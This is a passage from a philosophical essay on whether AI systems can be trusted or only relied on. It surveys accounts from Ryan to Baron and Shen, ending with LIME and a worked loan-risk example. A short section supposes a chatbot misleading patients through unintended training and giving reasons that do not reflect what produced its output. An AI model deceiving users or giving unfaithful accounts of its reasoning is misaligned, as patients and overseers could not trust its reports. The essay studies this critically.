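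On Ryan's view, then, the patient with the missed tumour has no complaint against the network, though she may have one against the people who made or used it. The manufacturer betrayed her if it knew that the network often missed tumours of this kind and kept quiet, and the hospital betrayed her if it stopped checking the results to save money. Nobody betrayed her if everyone took proper care and this was one of the errors to be expected from the published error rate.

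Feeling betrayed is also out of place when a person makes an honest mistake. If a careful radiologist overlooks a tumour, a patient who understands what happened might be angry without feeling betrayed. So the fact that betrayal is out of place after one misread scan doesn't show that the patient was merely relying on whoever read it. On this view, the radiologist differs from the network because she *could* have betrayed the patient, for instance by signing off scans she had not looked at.

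Opacity does not affect this argument. An engineer who traced the missed tumour to particular weights would have found a fault, but nothing resembling disloyalty. Von Eschenbach also concludes that it is not fitting to trust a deep network, but his reason is that we do not know how it works, which research might one day change. Ryan's objection would still apply if we understood the network better.

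Ferrario objects that anyone who applies an account of trust between people to machines must justify that choice. This is a fair point, but Ryan's case does not rest on any single account. He argues that machines satisfy none of the accounts that distinguish trust from reliance, so an opponent needs a new account that makes this distinction and that machines can satisfy.

### What patients might lose

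Hatherley reaches the same conclusion as Ryan and considers what it could mean for medicine. He contrasts a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday with a patient who trusts the doctor who has managed his painful illness for 15 years. He likens talk of trusting an AI system to talk of trusting the sun to rise in the east, where there is confidence but nobody to trust.

Hatherley expects AI to take over some of the doctor's authority. If a system diagnoses an illness more accurately than doctors do, a doctor who knows this ought to accept its diagnosis even when she disagrees. Patients would then depend on diagnoses from a system they cannot trust, and their relationship with their doctors would become shallower. The lack of trust would be harmless if AI remained a tool like a thermometer, because patients who rely on a thermometer can still trust the doctor who reads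 it.

The evidence that AI had reached this level was thin when Hatherley wrote. He cites a review that found deep learning matched clinicians at some diagnostic tasks, but he warns that the underlying studies were weak. The reviewers' search returned 31,587 articles, of which only 14 compared people and machines on the same test data.

Even if the machines are better, the loss of trust doesn't necessarily follow. The patient with the missed tumour may have trusted her doctor to choose a good method, notice when a result didn't fit the symptoms, and be honest about what was uncertain, rather than to read scans. A doctor can do those three things while using a network that reads scans better than she can. Hatherley's worry is strongest where the hospital expects the doctor to follow the network every time, which leaves her no such discretion.

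In 2019 DeCamp and Tilburt raised a related concern about language, which Durán and Pozzi summarise. If people speak of trusting AI when they mean that it is accurate, they may come to judge doctors by accuracy alone. Doctors would sometimes be less accurate than the AI, and patients would undervalue the motives and judgement that make a doctor worth trusting. Surveys of patients could test this prediction. People have long spoken of trusting their watches and cars, apparently without thinking less of their friends. The effect is more plausible with a diagnostic system, because it competes with doctors at the work patients come to them for.

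Mainz (2023) replies in *Medical AI* that it does not matter if AI cannot be trusted in this sense. If trust requires motives, a statistical model is obviously not trustworthy, but Mainz argues that patients mostly care whether its results are accurate and consistent. A footnote adds that bias in the results matters too.

The reply is right that an AI system's lack of good will is not a defect. But good will has a practical benefit that accuracy does not provide. A radiologist looking for tumours who notices a broken rib will mention it, because she cares about the patient and not just the question on the form. Nobody has to foresee the broken rib and test her on it, as they would with a network.

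Hatherley claims that trusting people usually gives them obligations, which Mainz also denies. He imagines a patient who will die without a blood transfusion from his daughter but refuses it on religious grounds. The patient trusts his doctor, who shares his faith, not to tell his wife that a transfusion could save him. The doctor keeps quiet and the patient dies. Mainz finds it implausible that the patient's trust created a moral obligation to keep quiet. But perhaps it did, and the obligation was outweighed by the man's life, much as the kidnapper's friend has some reason to keep a secret but a far better reason to call the police. Hatherley could in any case give up the claim, because doctors have professional obligations whether or not a patient trusts them, and a network has none.

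### Who answers for the error

Ryan has a practical reason for replacing the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". He thinks the first phrase diverts responsibility from the people who build and use these systems. If patients trust the network, then the network seems responsible when it fails them, and the manufacturer and the hospital are overlooked. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Durán and Pozzi discuss, expects some companies to exploit this by blaming a system's autonomy for the harm it does.

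In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns and acts in ways its makers cannot control, it's unfair to hold them responsible for what it does. Companies could use this argument to deny responsibility, but Ryan answers that they already have a duty to make sure their products are safe. If a self-driving car crashed because of a software fault, its maker could not excuse itself by saying that the car acted independently. If the threat of liability delays a product's release, Ryan thinks the delay is justified.

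Ryan applies the same reasoning to systems in which people and machines work together. Tavani and Jeff Buechner had argued that people can trust a mixed network such as the auction site eBay, including its software. Ryan replies that buyers rely on the software to process their payments and trust the company to deal with fraud. A passenger who gets bad service on a flight may resent the airline without resenting any particular employee, and resenting the booking system would be even stranger.

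This argument concerns the effects of calling AI trustworthy. It does not prove that people cannot trust machines, and the effects are not inevitable. A parent can trust a babysitter and still hold the agency that sent her responsible. Ryan himself notes that the expert group's guidelines, which call AI trustworthy, also demand mechanisms to ensure responsibility and accountability for what AI systems do. A company could evade responsibility just as well by calling its product reliable, if it could then say that a reliable product has occasional failures and this was one of them.

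Opacity matters here even if it has nothing to do with trusting machines. To find out who failed the patient, an investigator would want to know why the network missed her tumour. If its training data contained hardly any tumours of that kind, the manufacturer was probably careless. If the hospital's scanner produced images unlike those the network was designed for, the hospital may be at fault. If nobody can tell why the network missed the tumour, the manufacturer and the hospital can each blame the other.

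### Accounts with room for machines

Defenders of trust in AI now mostly argue that trust does not always require good will, rather than trying to show that AI systems have it.

#### Trust as not asking

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, accepts that one kind of trust can be placed only in people, but describes a second kind, which is to stop questioning whether something will do its job. A climber who trusts her rope in this sense doesn't think about whether it will hold. Someone who trusts an online calendar goes to the appointments it lists without questioning them. This is more than reliance, because a climber can rely on a rope while worrying that it will break.

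In the hospital, the doctor probably had this attitude. The patient may not have known that the network existed. If the doctor had stopped asking whether the network could be wrong, she trusted it, and the missed tumour would shake her in a way that a half-expected failure would not. Nguyen recognises that it is awkward to speak of objects betraying us. The doctor might well say that the network betrayed her, but she couldn't sensibly demand an apology from it, so "betrayed" would describe her shock and not a wrong that the network had done her.

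People can have this attitude toward things they do not understand, as most climbers do toward their ropes without knowing the chemistry of nylon. But having the attitude does not make it justified. A climber can inspect her rope for fraying and knows roughly what would weaken it. The doctor does not know which kinds of scan confuse the network, so it is harder for her to tell when she should start questioning it again.

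#### Obligations without motives

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue that the missing norm comes from a system's function. A heart ought to pump blood and a smoke alarm ought to sound when there is smoke, although neither has motives. They argue that an AI system likewise has obligations that derive from its function, and that it is trustworthy to the extent that it meets them. They were still defending this account against commentators in 2025. In related work, Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that we are entitled to trust someone to do what a norm requires of them unless we have a reason not to. If that principle extended to machines, patients could trust a diagnostic system by default.

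On this account, the network failed to meet an obligation when it missed the tumour, because finding tumours is its function. It might still be trustworthy overall, as a good smoke alarm might be after one failure. Opacity matters only where a system's function includes giving people reasons. A network that advises a doctor on treatment arguably needs to explain its output, but one that sorts scans into a queue may not.

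Designers choose a system's function, and they may not choose it for the user's benefit. A lender could build a program to find the customers who will pay the most in penalty charges. Even if the program performed that function perfectly, the lender's customers would have every reason not to trust it. Von Eschenbach rules out this case by requiring the trusted party to act on the truster's behalf, and a purely functional account needs a condition that also rules it out.

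#### Handing over authority

In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) describes doctors who use medical AI as giving it discretionary authority over a medical question, meaning that they let it settle the question within limits. A hospital might, for example, let a program estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. As Durán and Pozzi explain, this counts as trust when the doctor both predicts that the program will work and holds that it *ought* to work. The obligation to make it work falls on the people who developed it and invited doctors to use it.

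The doctor who accepted the network's reading has a grievance against its developers if they promised more than it could do. The patient's grievance is less direct, because she did not hand over any authority herself. Opacity limits what the developers can honestly promise. If they understand the network no better than the doctor does, they cannot vouch for its behaviour on unusual scans and can only give assurances about the conditions in which they have tested it.

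Durán and Pozzi object that Nickel's account seems to describe trust in developers rather than in AI. That description is fair but doesn't identify much of a flaw, since Nickel says he wants to avoid committing himself to trust in the applications themselves. His account explains why using AI can involve real trust, but it does not refute Ryan's main claim.

#### Agency in a weak sense

Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional machines*, go further and credit AI with a minimal form of agency. According to Durán and Pozzi, they compare AI to a type of key once used in Berlin, which its owner could not take out of the lock without locking the door. The key helps to enforce a rule, so in a weak sense it acts. On this view, people have reason to doubt an AI system's "intentions" if its results discriminate against some patients, and more reason to be confident in them if they can interpret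 the system. Transparency therefore directly supports trust. But the key is not responsible for the rule it enforces, and if agency requires so little, it can't supply the responsibility that Ryan found missing.

#### Trust as efficient reliance

In *Trust does not need to be human*, Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) replied to Hatherley with an account of trust based on monitoring. Someone who hires a detective to follow her husband may rely on him to be faithful, but she does not trust him. Similarly, they hold that a doctor trusts a system when she relies on it with little checking. Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance without checking should be anything more than reliance. Most people, for example, rely on their kitchen floor without ever inspecting it.

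Ferrario's article of December 2025 avoids the problem by giving up the sharp line between reliance and trust. He treats trust as a property that all reliance has to some degree. He first asks whether reliance is appropriate, which in decision-making depends on how well the person and the system perform together. Trust measures how efficient appropriate reliance is, and it is high when the person does little monitoring or has strong confidence in the system's reliability. He adds that reliance should be calibrated, meaning that the system's real capabilities should cause it.

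Suppose a network misreads five of 100 scans, and a doctor who rereads a scan always spots an error. One doctor rereads all 100 and catches the five mistakes. A second rereads only the 20 scans that the network marked as uncertain, which happen to include all five mistakes. She gets equally good results but relies on the network more efficiently, so she trusts it more in Ferrario's sense. A third doctor rereads nothing. He saves the most time, but five patients get the wrong result, so his reliance on those five readings is not appropriate.

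On this account, opacity makes high trust harder to achieve but not impossible. If doctors cannot tell which readings are doubtful, they must either check more readings or miss more errors. Anything that helps them find the doubtful readings makes high trust possible, whether it is an explanation, a dependable measure of uncertainty or good statistics about past mistakes.

The account does not cover betrayal. Applied to the missed tumour, it concerns whether the doctor should have checked that scan, given what she knew. Ryan would reply that this is a theory of sensible reliance labelled "trust". Ferrario comes close to agreeing, since he treats reliance as the more basic notion and suggests that trust may matter less in dealings with AI than people have hoped. Their remaining disagreement is partly about wording. Ferrario wants to keep "trustworthy AI" as a name for systems that merit reliance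 with little monitoring, whereas Ryan thinks the name misleads people about who is responsible.

### Machines that state reasons and intentions

A network that reads scans produces only a label, but a conversational system could tell the patient that it had looked at her scan carefully, give reasons for calling a shadow harmless, and promise to remind her to come back in six months. Ferrario notes that people already rely on programs such as ChatGPT and Claude for company and mental health support. The output of these programs often has the form of reasons, kind wishes and promises, which traditional accounts of trust treat as necessary.

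Ryan did not consider this case. He limited his argument to narrow AI, built for a specific task, and set aside anything with general human abilities as speculative, but his objections still apply quite well. A promise creates a commitment because other people can hold the person who made it to her word. If the chatbot never sends the promised reminder, the patient can complain to the company, but the chatbot has nothing to lose and cannot make amends. Its expressions of concern are also weak evidence that it cares, because a network that learned to write from human text will produce caring sentences whether or not anything matters to it.

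Some philosophers are less dismissive. According to Durán and Pozzi, Lewis and Marsh argued in 2022 that it is unjustified to reserve agency and intentions for humans. They connect a machine's ability to betray people with its purpose and with the possibility of deception. If a chatbot posed as a patient's adviser but its operator had built it to sell her supplements, she would have good grounds for feeling betrayed. But the operator chose to deceive her, so Ryan could agree and say that the operator betrayed her. He would find it harder to explain a chatbot that misled patients because of something it had picked up in training that nobody intended. If the company had tested it with reasonable care, the patient would have been deceived without any human deceiving her.

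Ferrario expects that the persuasiveness of language models will encourage some scholars to keep describing trust in AI in human terms. His account suggests a reason for caution. A patient who checks a chatbot's advice less carefully because it sounds warm and confident saves effort, but her reliance is no better matched to how reliable the chatbot is.

Von Eschenbach wanted people to know why a system reached its decision. A chatbot will give reasons whenever someone asks, but those reasons are another output of the same network and may not describe what actually produced the diagnosis. The same is true of anything it writes about its own intentions. If engineers ever built a system that did have motives or commitments, its opacity would become relevant, because people would need a way to find out what those motives were without relying on the system's own account.

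## The view that proven reliability is enough without transparency

Long before deep learning, physicists relied on Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer runs a huge number of random trials and estimates the answer from the overall pattern. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that some of these simulations were impossible to follow in practice, and physicists used them anyway.

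Computational reliabilism defends this practice by holding that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliably correct, even if no one understands how it works. Its defenders don't need to claim that a network has good will or makes promises, so the objection that machines have no motives has little force against it. Its main opponents are people who, like von Eschenbach, think that good results without understanding are not enough.

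### From an espresso machine to a simulation

The view goes back to the American philosopher Alvin Goldman, who argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. A child who counts two apples and two more is justified in believing that there are four, even if she can't explain why counting works. Goldman compared such processes to an espresso machine. If today's good cup came from a reliable machine rather than by luck, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too.

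Durán and Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations. They argued that a belief based on a simulation's results is justified if the simulation is reliable. They were answering the worry that scientists could not justifiably believe the results of most simulations if justification required checking every step. Mathematicians once had a similar worry about infinity. Nobody can check every whole number, but mathematicians can prove statements about all of them by methods such as induction.

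The computer scientist Julian Newman suggested that opacity is only a symptom of bad engineering, and that well-organised software would not be opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates some opacity, because programmers manage large projects by hiding the details of each part from the people who work on the others.

The reliability required of an algorithm has to depend on how much harm an error would do. Durán and Formanek say only that the next results of a reliable simulation are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable one that was lucky once. Durán and Pozzi require an algorithm to give outputs of scientific value "more often than not". A program that chose the right dose of chemotherapy for 51 patients in every 100 would apparently meet that standard, but no hospital should use it.

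Another difficulty is deciding which process's reliability to measure. Suppose a program chooses doses for 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have kidney disease. It chooses correctly for 970 of the 980 patients without kidney disease, but for only five of the 20 with it. Its success rate is 97.5 per cent overall and 25 per cent for kidney patients. A doctor treating a kidney patient could truthfully call the program reliable or unreliable, depending on which rate she uses. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every form of reliabilism. Durán and Pozzi raise the related question of whether doctors may keep relying on a generally reliable system that wrongly classifies a cancer patient as healthy. Even a very good system can make a single error, so the answer depends on whether the patient belongs to a group for whom the system often fails.

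### Evidence from outside the box

If nobody can follow the program's steps, the evidence of its reliability has to come from elsewhere. Durán and Formanek list four sources. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. The third is the past successes and failures of the techniques involved, and the fourth is expert judgement. Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic, but they accept that it matters more in climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

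Durán and Formanek's example of robustness analysis comes from Marco Ajelli and colleagues, who compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts. The other divided the population into regions connected by travel and assumed that people within a region mix evenly. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would fall ill, which the researchers attributed to the assumption of even mixing. Durán and Formanek conclude that scientists have good reason to believe the predicted timing. That seems right up to a point, but agreement between models is good evidence only about the assumptions on which they differ. Both simulations used the same starting conditions, and a mistake in those could have led both to the same wrong date.

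Durán and Pozzi describe three kinds of evidence that an AI system is reliable. The first is technical performance, including accuracy, error rates and the handling of data. The second is how well the system fits established science, including the theories and findings built into it. The third is acceptance after debate among experts and in the wider community. They illustrate this debate with BenevolentAI, a company whose system searches medical literature and data for new uses of drugs. The system identified baricitinib as a promising treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in certain patients, and the team that had used the system agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them.

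These critics improved the result without opening the black box, but they could do so because baricitinib is a drug that anyone can study without the algorithm. Experts who wanted to scrutinise one defendant's risk score would have much less evidence to work with.

Expert scrutiny also depends on trust among the experts. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, starts from the philosopher John Hardwig's observation that modern scientists divide their work so finely that no single researcher can justify the whole result. Each must trust the others to answer for their part. Koskinen denies that AI developers can take this kind of responsibility for what an opaque system does with its data. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that they can, and adds that science done entirely by humans is also uncertain, because any conclusion drawn from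 a limited number of observations might be wrong.

Peters is right that uncertainty alone cannot disqualify AI. But when a scientist's result looks odd, her colleagues can ask how she got it. A developer can explain how she collected the data and tested the network, but not how the network reached a particular result. She can take responsibility for the testing, and computational reliabilism is right only if that is enough to justify trusting the result.

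Durán and Pozzi admit that researchers rarely have every kind of evidence they would like, so the few kinds they have may count for too much. They call this "the tyranny of the few", and they do not know how many kinds would be enough.

### A dose of chemotherapy

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the view to medicine. They imagine dose-AI, an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that if dose-AI is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose it recommends is right, even though none of them can say how the system calculated it.

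In medicine, they give particular weight to expert knowledge, partly because a system's reliability varies from one hospital to another. Their example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which they say was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A hospital therefore cannot assume that such a system will be as reliable there as it was elsewhere.

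People can easily assume a system is reliable when they should establish that it is. Durán and Jongsma themselves describe COMPAS in a footnote as "highly accurate", but it was right only 65 per cent of the time in the comparison with online workers.

Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability justifies believing an algorithm's output, but that acting on it takes further deliberation by the doctor and the patient. If a reliable algorithm warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the algorithm, and both are trying to be safe. Patients' priorities matter too. A cancer patient may care more about avoiding suffering than about living as long as possible, so Durán and Jongsma want systems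 to rank suitable treatments instead of recommending only one.

This division of labour works well when the deliberation is about values, but less well when the doctor doubts the output itself. A patient swollen with fluid weighs more than usual, for example, and her doctor will want to know whether dose-AI used her weight. The doctor can't learn that from the system's excellent record with other patients.

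### The regress of explanations

Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency would not give doctors better reasons to believe an opaque system. Suppose a network, A, classifies photographs of moles as harmless or as one of several kinds of skin cancer. To make A understandable, engineers build a second algorithm, P, which shows how a mole's size, shape and colour are connected with A's diagnosis. A doctor looks at P's output, perhaps a heat map laid over the photograph, and believes she can now see how A works. But P may have left out something A relies on, and she has no more insight into P than she had into A. A third algorithm that explained P would raise the same doubt.

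Durán and Pozzi see two ways to stop this regress. One is to keep adding explanations until one is simple enough for people to check themselves, but they think this would take so many layers that it would be useless. Even then, someone would have to show that every layer correctly described the one below. The other is to accept one of the explanations on faith, but then the doctor might as well have accepted the diagnosis on faith.

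The argument is a good warning against taking a persuasive picture at face value, but it does not distinguish understanding P from knowing that P is faithful to A. If P is a short list of rules that the doctor can read in a minute, no third algorithm is needed to explain it. She still has to find out whether the rules match what A does, but engineers can test that. They could run A and P on 10,000 new photographs and count the disagreements. If colour decides a case according to P, they could change the colour and see whether A's diagnosis changes.

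Even perfect agreement in such tests would not prove that P describes how A reaches its answer, because networks that behave identically can work differently inside. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) suggests also checking whether different explanation methods produce the same explanation in comparable situations. This check resembles the comparison of the two epidemic simulations and has the same weakness, because methods that share a flawed assumption may agree on a wrong explanation.

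All these checks test P's reliability from outside, and computational reliabilists can hardly object to that. If a good record can justify belief in dose-AI's doses, as they hold, then a good record of matching A can justify belief in P's explanations. So on their own theory, the regress does not rule out justified explanations.

Durán and Jongsma seem to partly accept this, since near the end of their discussion they add transparency to the list of things that contribute to reliability, and even call it "necessary, although not sufficient". That is difficult to reconcile with their abstract, where they say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. It would be more consistent to treat a tested explanation as one useful kind of evidence among several.

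### Whether reliability faces the same regress

The hospital believes that dose-AI is reliable because it did well in validation, but a sceptic can ask why the validation should be trusted. Durán and Formanek recognise this problem and give the example of a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which starts by placing people at random. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, the results are worthless, however good the rest of the simulation is. Justified belief therefore depends on a chain of reliable processes. In a footnote, they raise the question of where this chain ends and say that they cannot answer it.

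Goldman's original theory stops the regress because it requires only that the process *be* reliable, not that anyone know it is. Suppose a man takes a thermometer from a drawer full of broken ones and happens to pick the only one that works. On the simplest reading of the theory, he is justified in believing what it shows. But this doesn't help a hospital decide which thermometer to buy.

Durán and Formanek therefore divide the question into two parts. A scientist may believe a result because a reliable simulation produced it, without justifying each step of the simulation. But if she claims that the simulation is reliable, or that a method of testing it is reliable, she must give reasons. This second part makes their theory much closer to what scientists do, but it also brings back the regress.

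The regress is less damaging here than it seems, since every theory of justification has to stop somewhere. The chain should end in something that people can check without another algorithm. The evidence for a skin cancer detector soon does, because a pathologist can examine the mole under a microscope. Her judgement may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on the network. A chain of explanations can also end this way if it leads to an experiment, such as changing the colour of a mole in an image to see whether the network's output changes.

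Reliability may be as hard to establish as transparency when a program's predictions cannot be checked against outcomes. If a judge keeps a defendant in prison because a program predicts that he would reoffend, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. The program can be tested only on people whom judges did release, and they may differ from him in ways that affect their risk of reoffending.

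### Kinds of trust that suit a machine

In 2025 the philosopher Sam Baron argued that people don't need explanations in order to trust AI. The argument of Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, has the following structure:

1. Some kinds of trust plausibly require an explanation of how the trusted party decides.
2. Those kinds of trust are not appropriate for AI.
3. The kinds that are appropriate for AI do not require an explanation.
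4. So explainability is not necessary for the trust in AI that matters.

He explained the premises in an interview for *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of a philosophy programme on Australia's ABC radio. The first premise concerns what he calls strong trust. If I trust someone in this sense to look after my cat, I expect her to do it out of good will or a moral commitment to me. I can't reasonably expect that without some idea of why she acts as she does. The second premise rests on his view that present AI systems lack the kind of mind that good will requires, and that trusting them in this way is therefore a mistake.

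For the third premise, Baron turns to moderate kinds of trust, such as Nguyen's unquestioning attitude and the discretionary authority that Nickel describes. Both build on reliance. He argues that reliance on a diagnostic system depends on how accurate it is and whether it stays accurate across patients and countries, and that people can measure both without looking inside the system.

Baron even thinks people can rely on something that nobody could ever explain. Suppose someone finds an alien device in a field that recommends recipes. She tries them for a long time, and they almost always suit her taste. It seems reasonable for her to go on using the device. Baron says an explanation would make the device easier to rely on, but he doesn't think she needs one.

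The example is convincing, partly because recipes are an easy case. She finds out the same evening whether the device was right, and a bad recipe ruins only one dinner. If the device recommended prison sentences, she could not check the result so directly.

A weaker part of his case for the unquestioning attitude is his claim that adopting it is partly a decision, which people may make for practical reasons, since they would get little done if they kept questioning everything they use. That explains why people stop asking questions, but not why it is safe to stop. The long record of good performance has to justify that, as he also recognises.

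The argument also works only if he has considered every relevant kind of trust. A loan applicant who wants to know whether her postcode decided her application doesn't expect good will from the network, but she often needs an explanation, so her case doesn't fit the division between the first and third premises.

Baron could reply that she is asking whether to trust the lender. He says in the interview that when people speak of good will or moral commitment around an AI system, they are trusting the people who design and use it. He also accepts that explanations matter for other reasons. If the Australian government used an opaque system to tell someone they owed a large welfare debt, "AI worked it out" would not be a satisfying explanation, because they could not use it to challenge the decision. He adds that society might be morally healthier if people insisted on understanding complex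 systems, even if some efficiency were lost. His conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because he leaves open that a government should explain its decisions even where trust doesn't require it.

Ning Fan replied in the same journal, *Philosophy & Technology*, with a short article, *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning enough past cases to support a conclusion about future ones, while Fan holds that they cannot, because the system is opaque. Robertson sides with Baron and considers Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

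Good past performance can sometimes justify confidence in a process that nobody understands. Sailors, for example, used tide tables before Newton explained the tides. So opacity alone doesn't disqualify every such system, but it plausibly makes a record of good performance harder to judge. Past cases are a guide to future ones only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and people who understand a process have a better idea of which ways those are. Someone who knows that their espresso machine needs clean water will be careful with it in a town with hard water, but the owner of the alien device doesn't know whether moving to another country will stop it working properly. The dispute between Fan and Baron is largely about how much a record of good performance can show.

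Thomas J. Mitchell, also writing in *Philosophy & Technology*, reaches a more modest conclusion. He accepts that modern AI systems become so complex that people cannot reliably predict what they will do or easily examine it afterwards, but he argues that this should not *entirely* prevent us from trusting them. He leaves aside all other reasons for caution.

His conclusion is plausible partly because a person can predict how good a system's outputs will be without being able to predict each one. Almost anyone can foresee that a strong chess program will beat a human opponent, even though the opponent can't foresee its next move. For a patient, predicting the quality of the outputs matters more than predicting each one, but it is possible only where there is a clear standard of success, as there is in chess but not in parole decisions.

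### Trust as a prediction about behaviour

Max Shen, a machine learning researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, argues in *Trust in AI* (2022) that being able to run an AI system at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that interpretability is neither.

Shen treats AI as a tool without moral agency, so that trusting it means predicting what it will do. A user begins by specifying a "contract", which states the task, the kinds of cases it covers, and what counts as success. She then collects evidence about the system's behaviour, which Shen calls behaviour certificates. These might be test results or a mathematical proof that a certain design always behaves in a certain way. How trustworthy the system is for that contract is then a conditional probability:

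trustworthiness = P(the system fulfils the contract, given the evidence about its behaviour)

The same network can score high on one contract and low on another. For example, Dose-AI might be trustworthy for adults with breast cancer but untrustworthy for children.

A user can learn more by running a system at will than by looking up its record, because the user chooses the cases. The doctor with the swollen patient could enter the patient's details twice, once with her present weight and once with her usual weight, and see whether the dose changed. The doctor would learn what she wanted to know about this patient without knowing how the network works inside. Many requests for an explanation are "what if" questions like this one, which a person can answer by experiment.

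Shen's claim that such access is necessary seems too strong if it means that everyone who trusts a system must have it. The paper mentions heart patients who check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually stop as they come to trust it. They can observe the pacemaker but can't run it at will, so they rely on engineers who tested it before the operation. Somebody may need to have had this access, but most people will have to trust those who did.

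The claim that access is *sufficient* also needs qualifying. Users can measure performance directly if they have plenty of examples of the cases they care about. Otherwise, Shen says, they must infer it from other evidence, and being free to run the system does not tell them which inputs it will receive in the future. Shen acknowledges that interpretability can help when a contract is vague and can reduce the amount of data users need. But users may then have to ask whether the explanation is trustworthy, which leads back to the regress.

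Shen would like people to express even ethical requirements as quantities computable from a system's behaviour. This is possible for some requirements, such as a limit on the difference in error rates between two groups, but less clearly so for a requirement about the grounds on which a court may punish someone.

### Accurate, but for the wrong reasons

Defenders of reliability have to answer an example from Durán and Pozzi. In 2016 Wu and Zhang described a neural network that classified photographs of faces as criminal or non-criminal from features such as the curve of the mouth and the distance between the eyes. Durán and Pozzi give its reported accuracy as 95 per cent. They imagine a judge who sends someone to prison because of the curve of his nose. They argue that even if the network is reliable, the judge would violate the person's rights and abandon fair and unbiased judgement.

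A reliabilist might first question the network's accuracy, with good reason. Suppose the network correctly classifies 95 per cent of criminals and 95 per cent of everyone else, and a town of 10,000 people has 100 criminals. It correctly identifies 95 of them, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 other residents. Only 95 of the 590 people it flags, or 16 per cent, are criminals, so a judge who believed every flag would usually be wrong.

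But the objection would hold even if the network improved until nearly everyone it flagged had committed some crime. Sentencing people by their faces would still be wrong, because a court should punish a person for something he did, on evidence he can dispute. He can challenge a witness who claims to have seen him at the scene, but he can't dispute his own facial features.

The reliabilist can reply with Durán and Jongsma's distinction between belief and action. The judge might be justified in believing that the man is a criminal without being justified in sentencing him for it. This reply preserves computational reliabilism as a theory of belief, but it also means that proven reliability isn't enough for the judge's decision.

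He doesn't need transparency to know what is wrong with the network, because its only input is a face, which gives it no evidence about what the man did. Durán and Pozzi also use this network to argue against transparency, pointing out that someone who could see how it classified each photograph would still not understand the causes of crime.

Opacity becomes important if the program instead receives the whole case file, including the charges, earlier convictions and a photograph. Even if its predictions are accurate, the judge can't tell whether the defendant's face affected the result. As Shen would recommend, the judge could have someone replace the photograph and run the program again. If the result changed, the judge would know that the face had affected it. But this test works only for factors that somebody suspects and can vary separately.

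*Justifiability and AI* suggests another way to answer the objection. It proposes asking whether an algorithm is justifiable, which is different from asking for an explanation of it. The argument draws on a distinction between motivating reasons, for which someone actually acted, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the action whether or not they moved anyone. For example, a teacher might give an essay a high mark because she likes the student, although the essay deserves the mark. Her motivating reason is bad, but there are good normative reasons for the mark.

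A judge could therefore look for good reasons for a sentence without knowing what produced the program's output. If the evidence in the file supports the sentence, the judge can rely on that evidence, and the program adds little. Otherwise, the program's accuracy can't make up for the lack of support.

In medicine, an accurate prediction is often enough to justify a decision. If a network accurately predicts from a scan that a tumour will spread, that is a good reason to treat it, even if nobody knows which pattern in the image the network detected. The patient wants the treatment to work and has no reason to object if the pattern is a strange one. By contrast, a defendant who is sent to prison because of his face has reason to object, however accurate the network is.

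## The view that the black box should be opened or replaced

A defendant cannot learn from a program's record of accurate predictions whether its estimate of his risk depends on his photograph. Many computer scientists treat this opacity as an engineering problem. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the general name for methods that make a model's outputs or workings understandable to people. Some researchers explain an opaque model's outputs after the fact, some want to replace the model with one that people can understand, and others try to work out what a network computes from its internal activity.

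Whatever the method, a good explanation has to be faithful, which means it describes what actually produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can still sound sensible. For example, a lender could tell every rejected applicant that their income was too low, and most would believe it, even if the network had used other factors.

### Explaining an output afterwards

A post hoc explanation is one produced afterward for a model that is not itself understandable. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the best-known methods for producing such explanations. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each without examining its internal workings, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.

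Suppose a network estimates the risk that a loan applicant will fail to repay, and she has debts of £20,000. To keep the arithmetic short, only the debt varies here, and there are five copies instead of thousands:

| Debt | Network's estimate of risk | Weight | Simple formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 30% | 0.1 | 15% |
| £15,000 | 16% | 0.5 | 19% |
| £20,000 | 22% | 1 | 23% |
| £25,000 | 28% | 0.5 | 27% |
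| £30,000 | 36% | 0.1 | 31% |

The formula is the straight line with the smallest total error, where each error is squared and multiplied by its weight. It gives 23 per cent for a debt of £20,000 and rises by 4 percentage points for every extra £5,000. The applicant would learn that her debt counts against her, and roughly by how much. A real network has many inputs, so the formula has a number for each, and the user can limit the formula to the few inputs that matter most.

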